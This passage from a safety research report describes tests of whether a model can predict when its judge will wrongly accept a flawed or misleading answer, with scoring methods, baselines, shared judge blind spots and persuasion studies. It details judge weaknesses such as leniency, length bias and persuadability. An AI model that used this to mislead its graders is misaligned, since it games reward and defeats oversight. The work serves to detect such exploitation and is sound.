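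The question is worth asking both with and without telling the model the truth, because nobody supplies the truth during training. A model that does well only when told the truth can't yet recognise the judge's errors in answers it comes across. But it could still exploit those errors in its own answers, because it doesn't need to be told about a flaw it planted deliberately.

A developer can also show the model two wrong answers to one question and ask which the judge will accept. One solution might have the addition slip at the end, and the other might multiply 24 by 17 incorrectly in its first line. Knowing the subject or the judge's general leniency gives little help here, and guessing is right half the time. This comparison comes closest to the choice facing a policy that can't solve a problem and has to submit something. It works only if the judge's verdicts on the two answers differ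 reliably, and it measures only relative chances. A model may know that the judge accepts one mistake 60% of the time and another 10%, but neither is worth trying if the break-even confidence is 91%. To estimate the exploitable share, the developer still needs probabilities for single answers.

Finally, the developer can ask the model to predict its own grade before it answers. This format is the easiest to run at scale because no one has to prepare answers in advance. Its results are also the hardest to interpret, because a model that knows which subjects it is bad at will predict many of its low grades even if it knows nothing about the judge.

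### Whether models know what people get wrong

For human judges, the nearest evidence comes from research on exams, where test designers want to know how hard a question is without trying it on students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave more than 20 models exam questions with the correct answers, a format close to the one that supplies the truth, and asked how difficult students would find them. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge reading test, and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. All had difficulty ratings from real test-takers.

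The models were poor at ranking the questions by difficulty. Their mean rank correlation with the real difficulties was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 got 0.34. Ranking is more informative here than average difficulty because, as *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) notes, a model can get the average about right while putting the questions in the wrong order. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

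Li and colleagues attribute this partly to a "curse of knowledge". More than 90% of the models could solve 70% of the medical questions in the third that students found hardest. Asking a model to act as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The same problem could affect an error-prediction test, because a model that has just learned where a mistake is may expect the judge to see it too.

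They also conclude that models have little insight into their own limits, because the models' difficulty estimates barely predicted which questions they would get wrong themselves (an average AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the models were given the correct answers and asked how difficult the questions would be for students. They were not asked to predict their own errors.

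How a model is asked for a prediction makes a large difference. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a national US assessment. When models were asked directly what percentage of students would answer each question correctly, their estimates had almost no correlation with the real figures. The researchers then had models role-play up to 300 students of different abilities, answering each question as each student would, and counted the right answers. A combination of the best models reached correlations of 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the school grade.

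Models that were weaker at mathematics were often better at simulating students. Llama 3.3 70B solved 92% of the questions itself but simulated students relatively poorly, while Google's Gemma 2 9B solved 72% and simulated them well. This fits with the curse of knowledge, but it also suggests that some of the success comes from resemblance, since a weak model may get the same questions wrong as students do without understanding the students.

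The simulations were also much better at predicting whether students would go wrong than which wrong answer they would choose. The most common wrong answer among simulated students matched the most common one among real students on only 31–47% of questions, compared with 20–25% by chance. Knowing which wrong answer people find convincing is more useful for deceiving them than knowing whether they will go wrong. But getting a question wrong is different from accepting someone else's wrong answer, and a judge may be able to check a solution they couldn't have produced.

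### Drawing out the skill

Acquaye and colleagues' models went from a near-zero correlation to a strong one with no new training, so a low score on an error-prediction test can result from asking the model poorly. Developers call methods that bring out a model's best performance *elicitation*, and what a high score means depends on which method produced it.

The method that gives the model the least help provides only the item and a description of the judge, with no examples. If the model does well, it already knows something useful about judges of this kind and could use that knowledge from the first step of training. This is the most worrying positive result, because the developer has done nothing to teach the skill.

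The developer can instead add a summary of the judge's past behaviour, or some of its past verdicts. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) takes this approach with individual people. Its prompt combines an evaluator's earlier judgments, records of how they moved through the interface, and the explanations they gave afterwards. A language model then simulates that person's judgment of something new. Success with such help means that the model can apply information about a judge once it has it. A policy in training won't receive a written summary, but its rewards carry much of the same information. The result is less impressive if the summary leaves the model little to work out, as "This judge rarely checks the final sum" would.

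Fine-tuning (further training) on past verdicts helps most. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a small fine-tuned language model beat much larger prompted models at judging the difficulty of exam questions. The study used 1,443 reading and writing questions, sorted into easy, medium and hard. The small model, ConvBERT, was trained on questions with known difficulty and scored 0.625 on an agreement measure where 1 is perfect. The best prompted model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.578. All the prompted models struggled to recognise hard questions, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

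A high score after fine-tuning shows that the judge's errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. It doesn't show that the model knew the pattern beforehand, or that learning it took much ability. The developer can check whether the pattern is easy to learn by training a small, unrelated model on the same verdicts. If the small model does equally well, the result is better evidence about the judge than about the policy, although it is still a good reason to repair the judge. The number of verdicts needed also matters, because a model that can predict the judge after 50 examples will probably learn the judge's weaknesses from reward much sooner than one that needs 5,000.

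Fine-tuning may also make it harder for a model to hide its ability by deliberately doing badly. But it teaches the skill the test is meant to detect, so the developer should fine-tune a copy of the model, delete that copy afterwards and keep the verdicts out of the policy's training data.

### Predicting one's own grade

The closest existing experiment to an error-prediction test is by Ashley and colleagues, who wanted models small enough for a phone to identify questions they would answer badly and pass them to a larger model. They asked eleven models, with 0.9 billion to 120 billion parameters, to predict before answering each question what grade a judge would give their answer. The questions came from five datasets covering competition mathematics, medical diagnosis, factual trivia, scientific programming and undergraduate exams. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, saw all the models' answers to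 a question together and graded each one "great", "ok" or "bad", using a rubric that covered accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, formatting and adherence to instructions.

When the models had no help, their accuracy varied widely across datasets. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often did better than others. The smaller models typically did no better than random guessing, and some did worse.

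The researchers then gave each model a "report card" with its most common grade on each dataset and on each subject within the undergraduate exams. This improved prediction accuracy by up to 55%, averaged over the five datasets. They also fine-tuned four of the smaller models on the grades those models had received, which gave a mean improvement of up to 52%.

Both of these maximum gains came from one model, Llama 3.2 1B. The median improvement from report cards across the eleven models was 8%, and three models gained nothing or lost accuracy. Fine-tuning changed the results of the other three models it was tried on by +24%, +7% and −2%. The comparison is also rough, because the models were tested without help on three-quarters of the questions and with help on the remaining quarter, which for the competition mathematics was only eight problems.

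Llama 3.2 1B probably gained so much because its grades were uniform. Its most common grade was "bad" on four of the five datasets. A model that recognised which dataset a question came from and copied that dataset's grade from its report card would often be right, even if it couldn't tell which of its answers within the dataset the judge would like. Ashley and colleagues note that fine-tuning helped most where a model's grades were concentrated.

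Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the eleven models, so it was predicting grades from a copy of itself, though the prompt didn't tell it who the judge was. Its predictions still improved by 37% with its report card, the second-largest gain, so its unaided predictions left a lot of room for improvement. Sharing a judge's weights evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can predict the judge's grades well.

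Two further checks help show whether the models were predicting this particular judge. When GPT OSS 120B replaced Llama as the judge, it graded more harshly, but report cards still generally helped. The researchers also tried a reversed rubric that rewarded answers for being inaccurate, irrelevant and incoherent. Predictions became less accurate, but most models still beat random guessing on most datasets. Ashley and colleagues took this to mean that the models relied partly on the report cards and partly on an understanding of themselves or of the questions' difficulty. The result does show that the predictions could match an unusual judge to some extent. However, the prediction prompt included neither the rubric nor the judge's name, so the report card was presumably the models' only clue that the grading was reversed. Copying from it could explain much of their success.

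The experiment wasn't an error-prediction test, mainly because the judge could see the reference answers wherever the dataset had them. A judge with the answer key will usually grade a wrong answer as wrong, so predicting its grades depends mostly on a model's knowledge of whether it can solve the problem, not on its knowledge of the judge. The researchers also didn't check the grades against an independent measure of correctness, so they had no record of when the judge erred.

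Much of the set-up could be reused. The developer would hide the reference answers from the judge but keep them for scoring. Every model would assess the same finished answers instead of its own future ones. The developer would name the judge in the prompt and ask each model for the probability that the judge will be wrong.

### Inferring who the judge is

In training, a policy may not be told which judge is scoring it. Knowledge about a particular judge is then useful only if the policy can identify that judge, or if it can learn the same things from the rewards. *Inferring the Overseer* (Henry, 2024) describes an experiment, designed at a weekend research sprint, in which the same conversations would run in parallel. The model would be told the judge's true identity in one version, a false identity in another and nothing about the judge's identity in a third. The judge wouldn't be told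 about this arrangement.

The model guesses which of N possible judges it faces, and accuracy above 1/N means that it can infer something about the judge from the interaction. The experimenters also compare the model's scores under the true and false judge identities. Higher scores under the true identity would suggest that the model adapts to the judge it believes it has.

A model that adapts to its judge isn't necessarily exploiting errors, since it might be adopting a format that the judge prefers for good reasons. It could also guess the judge's identity correctly without knowing the judge's weaknesses. But the same three conditions could be used to test error prediction. If a model predicts Llama's errors just as well when the prompt says that the judge is Claude, its skill probably comes from general knowledge of judges or hard questions.

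## Scoring the test and ruling out simpler explanations

After the judge gives its verdicts, the developer has to measure how accurate the model's predictions were and check whether they reflect knowledge of this particular judge. Scoring is simplest when the test uses only wrong answers, because the judge then errs whenever it accepts one. The model only has to give a probability of acceptance.

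### Ranking, calibration and precision

AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen wrong answer that the judge accepted than to a randomly chosen one that it rejected, with ties counting as half. It depends only on how the model ranks the answers, not on the size of the probabilities, so a model that gives 2% to every accepted answer and 1% to every rejected one gets a perfect score.

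The Brier score does depend on their size. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the judge accepted the answer and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens, for example if the judge accepts about 80% of the answers to which the model gives 80%. Calibration alone isn't worth much, because a model can be calibrated without distinguishing the answers the judge accepts from those it rejects. If the judge accepts a quarter of all wrong answers, a model that gives each of them 25% is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.1875.

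The break-even argument depends on a different measure. A misleading answer is worth giving only if its chance of acceptance is above the break-even confidence, so we need to measure how often the model is right when it is most confident. If the model picks out some wrong answers that it predicts the judge will accept, its *precision* is the share of those that the judge does accept.

These scores can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose the judge accepts 100 of 400 wrong answers. Each model sorts the 400 answers into a "safe" group and a "not safe" group, then assigns each answer the true acceptance rate of its group.

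| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers marked as safe | 40 | 125 |
| Marked answers the judge accepts | 38 | 90 |
| Precision | 95% | 72% |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.087 |

Model B has the better AUC and Brier score because it finds 90 of the judge's 100 errors, while model A finds 38. But with Steinhardt's rewards, where the break-even is about 91%, only model A could increase its expected reward by misleading the judge. If the break-even were 60%, model B would be the greater worry, since misleading the judge would increase its expected reward on 125 answers, compared with 40 for model A. A developer who reports only AUC could therefore flag the wrong model as the greater risk.

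Some judges report a confidence with each verdict, and this readily available predictor of their errors gives a reference point for AUC. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports results for Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.57 to 0.70 on six sets of graded material, but did no better than chance on a seventh set, of learners' essays.

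### How many marked answers are enough

Model A's 95% precision is above the 91% break-even, but it is based on only 40 answers. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that works well near 0% and 100%, runs from 83.5% to 98.6%, so the true precision could be well below the break-even. If the model had marked 400 answers in a larger set and the judge had accepted 380, the precision would be the same, but the interval would run from 92.4% to 96.7%, entirely above the break-even.

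With 40 marked answers, a model passes only with a perfect record. The lower limit for 40 out of 40 is 91.2%, and a single rejection brings it below the break-even. At an observed precision of 95%, the developer needs about 190 marked answers for the model to pass. With that many, a model whose true precision is 95% would still pass only about half the time, because its observed precision will often be slightly lower. For an 80% chance of detecting such a model, the developer needs about 330 marked answers. If the model marks a tenth of all wrong answers, that requires about 3,300 answers known to be wrong.

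The number of marked answers needed depends heavily on the gap between the observed precision and the break-even. At 98% observed precision, about 65 marked answers are enough, but at 93% more than 700 are needed. Under the milder penalty that puts the break-even at 80%, the original 38 out of 40 is already enough. An interval that includes the break-even doesn't show that the model is safe, either. That would require an upper limit below the break-even, and model A's is well above it.

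Two common mistakes make an interval too optimistic. One is to try several cut-offs for "safe" and report the best. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* shows the effect in a related problem, where the researchers chose a confidence level below which a cheap judge should pass an item to an expensive one. When they chose the level on the same items they used to score it, the best combination involving Jev beat the best single judge by 2.0 points. When they chose it on half of the material and scored it on the other half, the largest gain was 1.5 points. The other mistake is to treat related answers as independent. If forty marked answers consist of eight rewordings of each of five solutions, they give little more information than five answers. The developer can allow for this by resampling whole questions, with all their answers, when computing the interval.

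### What a model could predict without knowing the judge

A model may score highly without any knowledge of the judge. The simplest way is to predict the judge's average error rate for every item, which is a strong baseline for the many judges that accept by default. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested language models as judges of feedback on 366 incorrect high-school programs. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A model that always predicted "accept" would have been right about more than three-quarters of the invalid outputs. *UDHRBench* (2026) found that, on a benchmark about human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged good answers, one of them by as much as twenty to one.

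Not every judge is lenient. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark, the judge POLLUX made 58 errors that affected whether an answer counted as correct, and 37 of them were underestimates. On the same benchmark, wrong answers judged correct made up 22% of DeepSeek-R1's errors and under 3% of POLLUX's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against assuming that a judge has the same error rates for every model it grades, so the developer should compute the baseline on the kind of answers used in the test.

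A constant guess can be hard to beat. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had twelve language models compare pairs of responses in seven languages and checked their verdicts against human preferences. Always giving the most common human label was right 66.0% of the time, and only one of the twelve judges was more accurate. Most did beat this baseline on a measure that gives rare labels equal weight, which is a reason to report more than accuracy. The judges were predicting human preferences, but a model that predicts a judge's verdicts can also do worse than a constant guess.

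The next baseline is item difficulty, which the developer can estimate from how often other models fail an item, provided those models are neither too strong nor too weak. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) points out that a model that answers nearly everything correctly may produce too little variation to separate hard items from easy ones, and that a very weak model's errors may not match the difficulty people experience.

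A third explanation is that a model unsure of its own answer simply assumes the judge will struggle too. To measure the model's uncertainty, the developer can have it solve each problem many times and count how often its answers agree. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found this count to be a strong baseline. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with graders that ranged from an answer key to weak judges. On new questions, models trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which to answer than the untrained model was when it sampled 32 answers per question and abstained where those answers disagreed most.

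Recording the model's own verdict on each solution, in a separate session, is also useful. If that verdict predicts the judge's verdict as well as the model's explicit prediction does, the model may only resemble the judge.

The last baseline is a small statistical model that uses only surface features such as length, format and the order of the answers. Ten of the twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer response more often than people did. For overall quality, the excess was 9 percentage points when one response was at least twice as long as the other, and it vanished when their lengths were similar. When the order of the responses was swapped, judges picked the first one both times in 15% of cases and the second both times in 4%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a baseline that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written an answer matched human labels 68.1%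 of the time, and no judge did significantly better. Surface features can also lead a judge to accept a very bad answer. In Wang's example, a weak judge accepted 1,550 for a problem whose answer was 12,000. The solution had worked out 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550, but it was short and in the expected format.

The developer can fit a regression that predicts the judge's acceptance from all the baselines, then add the model's prediction and measure how much the Brier score improves on held-out questions. That improvement estimates judge-specific skill. Even if the score doesn't improve, the policy may still be able to exploit the judge. For example, a judge that accepts anything long is easy to predict and exploit. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a grader that rewarded long answers caused them to spread to new questions in all eight runs.

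### Swapping the judge

Regression rules out only the explanations the developer has thought to measure. A more direct check is to ask the model about two judges with different known errors and see whether its predictions change in the right direction.

Suppose judges J and K each accept 100 of the same 400 wrong answers, including 70 that both accept. That leaves 60 answers that exactly one of them accepts. For each of the 60, the model estimates how likely each judge is to accept it, and the developer counts how often the model gives the higher probability to the judge that did. A model whose estimates depend only on how tricky an answer is will give both judges the same probability and score 50%. A model that gets 45 of the 60 right scores 75%, with an interval of roughly 63% to 84%, which is good evidence that it can tell the judges apart.

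If one judge is more lenient, the model can score well just by always choosing that judge. With 50 answers that only J accepts and 10 that only K accepts, always choosing J would score 83%. The developer can avoid this by scoring the two groups separately and averaging the results. Always choosing J then scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, which averages to 50%.

Two studies of how well models' internal signals predict mistakes show how much such a comparison can change a result. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's internal state carries information about its own correctness that another model's state lacks. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly, using the internal states of three models as they read the question. Across all questions, a classifier using another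 model's states usually did about as well as one using the model's own. But the models were right or wrong together on 75–80% of questions, so signs of one model's success also predicted another's. On only the questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, using the model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. The AUC for factual questions was also much lower on this subset than on the full set.

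Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection*, studied models that draw a box around a named object in a photograph. They found an internal signal that helped to flag boxes around the wrong object, but it mostly reflected the item. In cases where one model got an item right and another boxed the wrong object, the signal correctly identified which model had erred 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A modest score on a judge swap would therefore be unsurprising, even for a model with a high overall AUC.

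*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also found that a model does not consistently predict its own correctness better than other models predict it. If a model has so little special knowledge of itself, it would be optimistic to assume that an ordinary prediction about a judge comes from special knowledge of that judge.

Natural judges may not disagree often enough to supply many test items. A developer can create a second judge by giving the first one different instructions or by editing its verdicts. Yue and Vance built graders this way to control which errors the graders made. One grader rewarded a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a scrambling function so that its errors had no pattern a model could learn. When models trained against it made mistakes, they gave rewarded answers 83–85% of the time on the training questions but only 35–36% of the time on new ones, which is chance.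 A judge like this would be a useful check on an error-prediction test, because if a model appears to predict its errors on new items, something in the set-up is leaking the verdicts. The result is also a reason to keep questions used for fine-tuning out of the test, since a model that has memorised verdicts can appear to understand the judge.

### When the model and the judge make the same mistakes

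A model that fails the swap can still predict enough to be dangerous. Suppose it can identify only the 70 answers that both J and K accept. It scores 50% on the swap, but its precision is 100% and its AUC for each judge is 0.85. It could exploit either judge without identifying which one it faced. The swap measures only how well the model makes predictions specific to one judge, so the developer also needs to check the raw precision.

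Judges often seem to make the same mistakes. In *PRIMEAPE*, when one of the five best judges was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. The five agreed more with one another than with people (Cohen's kappa of 0.46 versus 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and judges from the same company's model family agreed barely more than judges from different families. Some of these shared errors may come from the human labels. Mikhailov and colleagues had a single annotator label each comparison, and in 57% of the cases where all five judges agreed with one another but not with the annotator, the judges preferred one response and the annotator saw a tie.

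*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that language models also repeat most of Jev's high-confidence errors. Moving to each company's more expensive model lowered the repeat rate only from 96.0% to 94.8%. If the errors were independent, the rate would have been about half. The models also repeated 86.5% of the high-confidence errors made by a second classifier, the Decider.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined what such overlap does to a judge's scores. Their starting point is a measure called error consistency,

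k = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would match on 82% of items. If they match on 91%, k is 0.5. The researchers' own version also takes account of the models' probabilities and of whether they choose the same wrong option.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and this relationship held after adjusting for the models' accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The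 researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

A policy that shares the judge's blind spots scores low on an error-prediction test because it fails to recognize the errors it should predict. The judge also accepts the policy's own mistakes when they fall in those blind spots. Giving the policy the correct answer to each test item corrects the score, but those mistakes still earn reward in training.

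The developer should therefore also measure how often the judge accepts the policy's wrong answers, and compare this with how often it accepts other models' wrong answers to equally hard questions. If the judge accepts 40% of the policy's wrong answers and 25% of the other models', the policy has an advantage whether or not it can predict the judge's errors.

Adding judges gives limited protection. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. In one of Yue and Vance's experiments, 76–88% of the correct answers that one strict judge rejected were also rejected by at least two of three others.

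### When the ground truth is wrong

Every score depends on labels for what is true, and some of those labels will be wrong. If the mistakes are random, they pull AUC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of recorded judge errors that aren't real errors, and b the share of recorded non-errors that are. The observed AUC is then

0.5 + (1 − a − b)(AUC − 0.5).

If a is 20% and b is 2%, a model with a true AUC of 0.80 appears to have an AUC of 0.73. A developer might therefore underestimate how well the model can predict its evaluator's errors.

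Mistakes in one direction can have the opposite effect. In the example of model A, suppose 40 of the 400 answers labelled wrong are in fact right. The judge accepts 38 of these 40 and 62 of the 360 that really are wrong, for the same total of 100. A model that is simply good at the subject could mark the 40 right answers as safe to pass and get 95% precision by finding the labeller's errors, without having learned anything about the judge's. Because the most confident predictions matter most here, the developer should have someone recheck whether every marked answer is really wrong before trusting the score.

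*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared rules for stating confidence and found that one-sided grading errors changed which rule looked better. Exact text matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers but accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so every error favoured whichever rule had given the answer less confidence. Random variation in a grader's marks can also reverse a close comparison. The developer can reduce that variation by averaging repeated runs, but averaging doesn't remove errors that always go the same way.

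When human raters disagree, an apparent judge error may only reflect one side of the disagreement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that, on material with several human raters, the raters were split on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Rounding also affected the results. On the essays, the Decider's grades averaged almost half a level below the human labels when the researchers rounded half-marks up, but almost exactly matched them when half-marks were rounded down. Scoring unanimous and disputed items separately shows how much a result depends on such choices.

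### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If a developer knows how often a judge errs, some of the damage to average scores is reversible. Let q₁ be the chance that the judge accepts a right answer and q₀ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. If the judge accepts a share p of all answers, the estimated share that are really right is

(p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*Catching One in Five* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978) and argues that developers who measure a judge's miss rate should use it to adjust the quality they report. For a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, an acceptance rate of 60% implies a true accuracy of 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this judge's raw scores are too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

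The developer has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from answers that people have labelled, and these estimates are usually the weak point. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for their uncertainty in a test of whether a model's failure rate is below some tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 25% and the judge flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. At a true failure rate of 25%, it would flag 27.5% of answers. With 10,000 judged answers but only 100 human labels, 25 of them for wrong answers, the model passes at the 5% level under the paper's formula only if the judge flags fewer than about 22%. About 98% of the variance comes from the human labels, so collecting more verdicts from the judge would hardly help. In *Beyond Consensus*, a regression fitted to a small set of human labels reduced the largest error in estimated quality to 1.2%, about half that of the best panel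 of judges.

These corrections adjust the average accuracy but can't identify which verdicts are wrong. They also assume that the judge's error rates stay the same, and exploitation changes those rates. In the invented example of the policy that solves 70% of its problems, the judge at first accepts 35% of the wrong answers and 80.5% of all answers, and the correction recovers 70% exactly. After the policy's mistakes have drifted to the last line, the judge accepts 60% of the wrong answers and 88% of all answers. A developer who still uses the old error rate gets a corrected accuracy of about 82%, although the policy still solves only 70% of its problems. Only fresh human labels on the policy's current answers would reveal the change.

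## What persuasion and deception evaluations can add

When a judge reads arguments or talks with a model before deciding, the model can lead the judge to a wrong verdict over several messages. Researchers have already measured how well models change people's minds and mislead other players in games. These evaluations record whether a model succeeded, and an error-prediction test would also record whether the model predicted that success beforehand.

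### Success at changing minds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader. Compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political, the AI persuaders moved people about 13 points. Ordinary crowd workers moved them 4.7 points, the top performers from a persuasion tournament 7.2, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite competitive debaters 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid preparation. In the fourth, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who talked to the AI gave 21p more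 than the control group, while those who talked to a canvasser gave 7p more.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This drop matters less for a judge who gives a verdict straight after the conversation.

The models didn't need to know whom they would persuade to get these results. In the attitude experiments, the researchers told every model to persuade by providing a lot of information. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness,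 and a persuader can make more claims without knowing anything about the listener.

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what someone else believes and wants. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports an experiment in which people acted on their own preferences. OpenAI's o3 model persuaded them 66% of the time, compared with 45% for human persuaders. One explanation the paper offers is that the model may have retrieved familiar arguments about the topic instead of tailoring its points to the listener. If so, its success rate is weak evidence that it could have predicted which listeners would be persuaded.

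These experiments don't rule out such foresight either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, but we can't tell from that figure whether the AI could have predicted which people would.

The policy positions also had no agreed right answer, so moving someone towards one wasn't a judge error. But the researchers could check the persuaders' factual claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. This suggests that a human judge with no reference material would miss many false claims, although the researchers didn't vary accuracy while keeping everything else the same.

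Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that xAI's Risk Management Framework relies on MASK, a benchmark of how readily models lie. Readiness to lie is a disposition, and a model that lies often may still lie badly. A high rate of lying therefore doesn't show that anyone would believe the lies or that the model could tell which ones people would believe.

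### Language models as the audience

When the judge is a language model, experiments can be much larger. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 legal cases on which appeal judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Each model judge then read the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates, and named the party that should win. The study used 20 model judges, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately.

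Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should win half the time if the quality of the arguments makes no difference. They defined a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as

|m₁ − m₂|/2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for each advocate and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75% of the time, the persuadability is 0.25. With the strongest advocate against the weakest, the stronger one won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. For the large proprietary models, which were versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, the range was about 66% to 79%.

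A low persuadability figure isn't always a good sign, because a judge that can't tell strong arguments from weak ones will seem hard to persuade. Suttle and Lillis found evidence that this was true of some of their judges. They deliberately chose cases without a clear right answer, so a win for the better advocate doesn't count as a judge error. Their results still provide a useful baseline for forecasts. With the most persuadable judge, a forecaster could predict about 90% of the verdicts between the strongest and weakest advocates by always backing the stronger one, without reading either argument. To test whether a forecaster can do more than pick the stronger advocate, a developer could compare several arguments by the same advocate.

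Measuring judge errors requires questions with known answers. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which one model argues for a false answer to a factual question and a second model, the listener, then answers it. The persuader's score is the share of questions on which the listener gives the false answer, and the listener's resistance is one minus that share. Every success is a judge error, but a listener might have given the false answer anyway, so the developer should also ask each question without any persuasion.

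Two formats from research on supervising AI allow the same measurement. In *consultancy*, one model argues to a judge for an answer that may be wrong. In *debate*, a second model argues for the opposing answer. An experimenter who knows the right answer can use either format to measure how often an advocate leads the judge to the wrong one. A model that can predict the judge's errors in consultancy may not be able to in debate, where the opponent may point out a flaw the judge would have missed. Suttle and Lillis also ran trials with a single advocate and found that persuadability had different features in the two settings. The developer should therefore test forecasts in whichever format training will use.

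Listeners also differ in how easily they are persuaded. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), a single persuader changed the belief of Microsoft's Phi-4 model in 35% of trials on one set of questions, and never changed the belief of GPT-4o-mini. A model that had learned how persuasive its messages were to Phi-4 would greatly overestimate its chances of persuading GPT-4o-mini.

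### Asking for a forecast before each message

A developer can turn a persuasion test into an error-prediction test by having the persuading model forecast the effect of each message. Before the conversation starts, the target gives a probability that some claim is true. The persuading model drafts a message and privately records the probability it expects the target to give after reading it. The target then reads the message and gives a new probability, and the process repeats for each message. The model has to record its forecast before the target responds, because otherwise it could just explain what had already happened.

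Most persuasion studies measure belief only at the beginning and end of a conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) points out that this shows whether a belief changed but not which moments changed it. Measuring belief after every message provides that information and gives the developer more forecasts to score.

Suppose a target gives each of four false claims a 40% chance of being true. Two models send identical messages, one about each claim, but make different forecasts.

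| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's belief afterwards | 70% | 45% | 65% | 40% | |
| Model A's forecast | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 162.5 |
| Model B's forecast | 65% | 45% | 65% | 45% | 12.5 |

Both models raise the target's belief by 15 points on average, so an ordinary persuasion test would score them equally. Model A correctly predicts only the average effect of its messages, which is still better than forecasting no change (an error of 387.5). Model B also predicts which claims the messages will work on. If the target accepts any claim it considers more than 50% likely, it wrongly accepts claims 1 and 3. Model B predicts exactly those two errors, while model A predicts that the target will accept all four claims.

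To compare a forecast with the break-even confidence, the developer also has to ask for the probability that the target will accept the claim. An expected belief of 55% could mean that the model assigns nearly all its probability to the target ending up at 55%, or that it assigns equal probability to 20% and 90%. The chance of acceptance is close to 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

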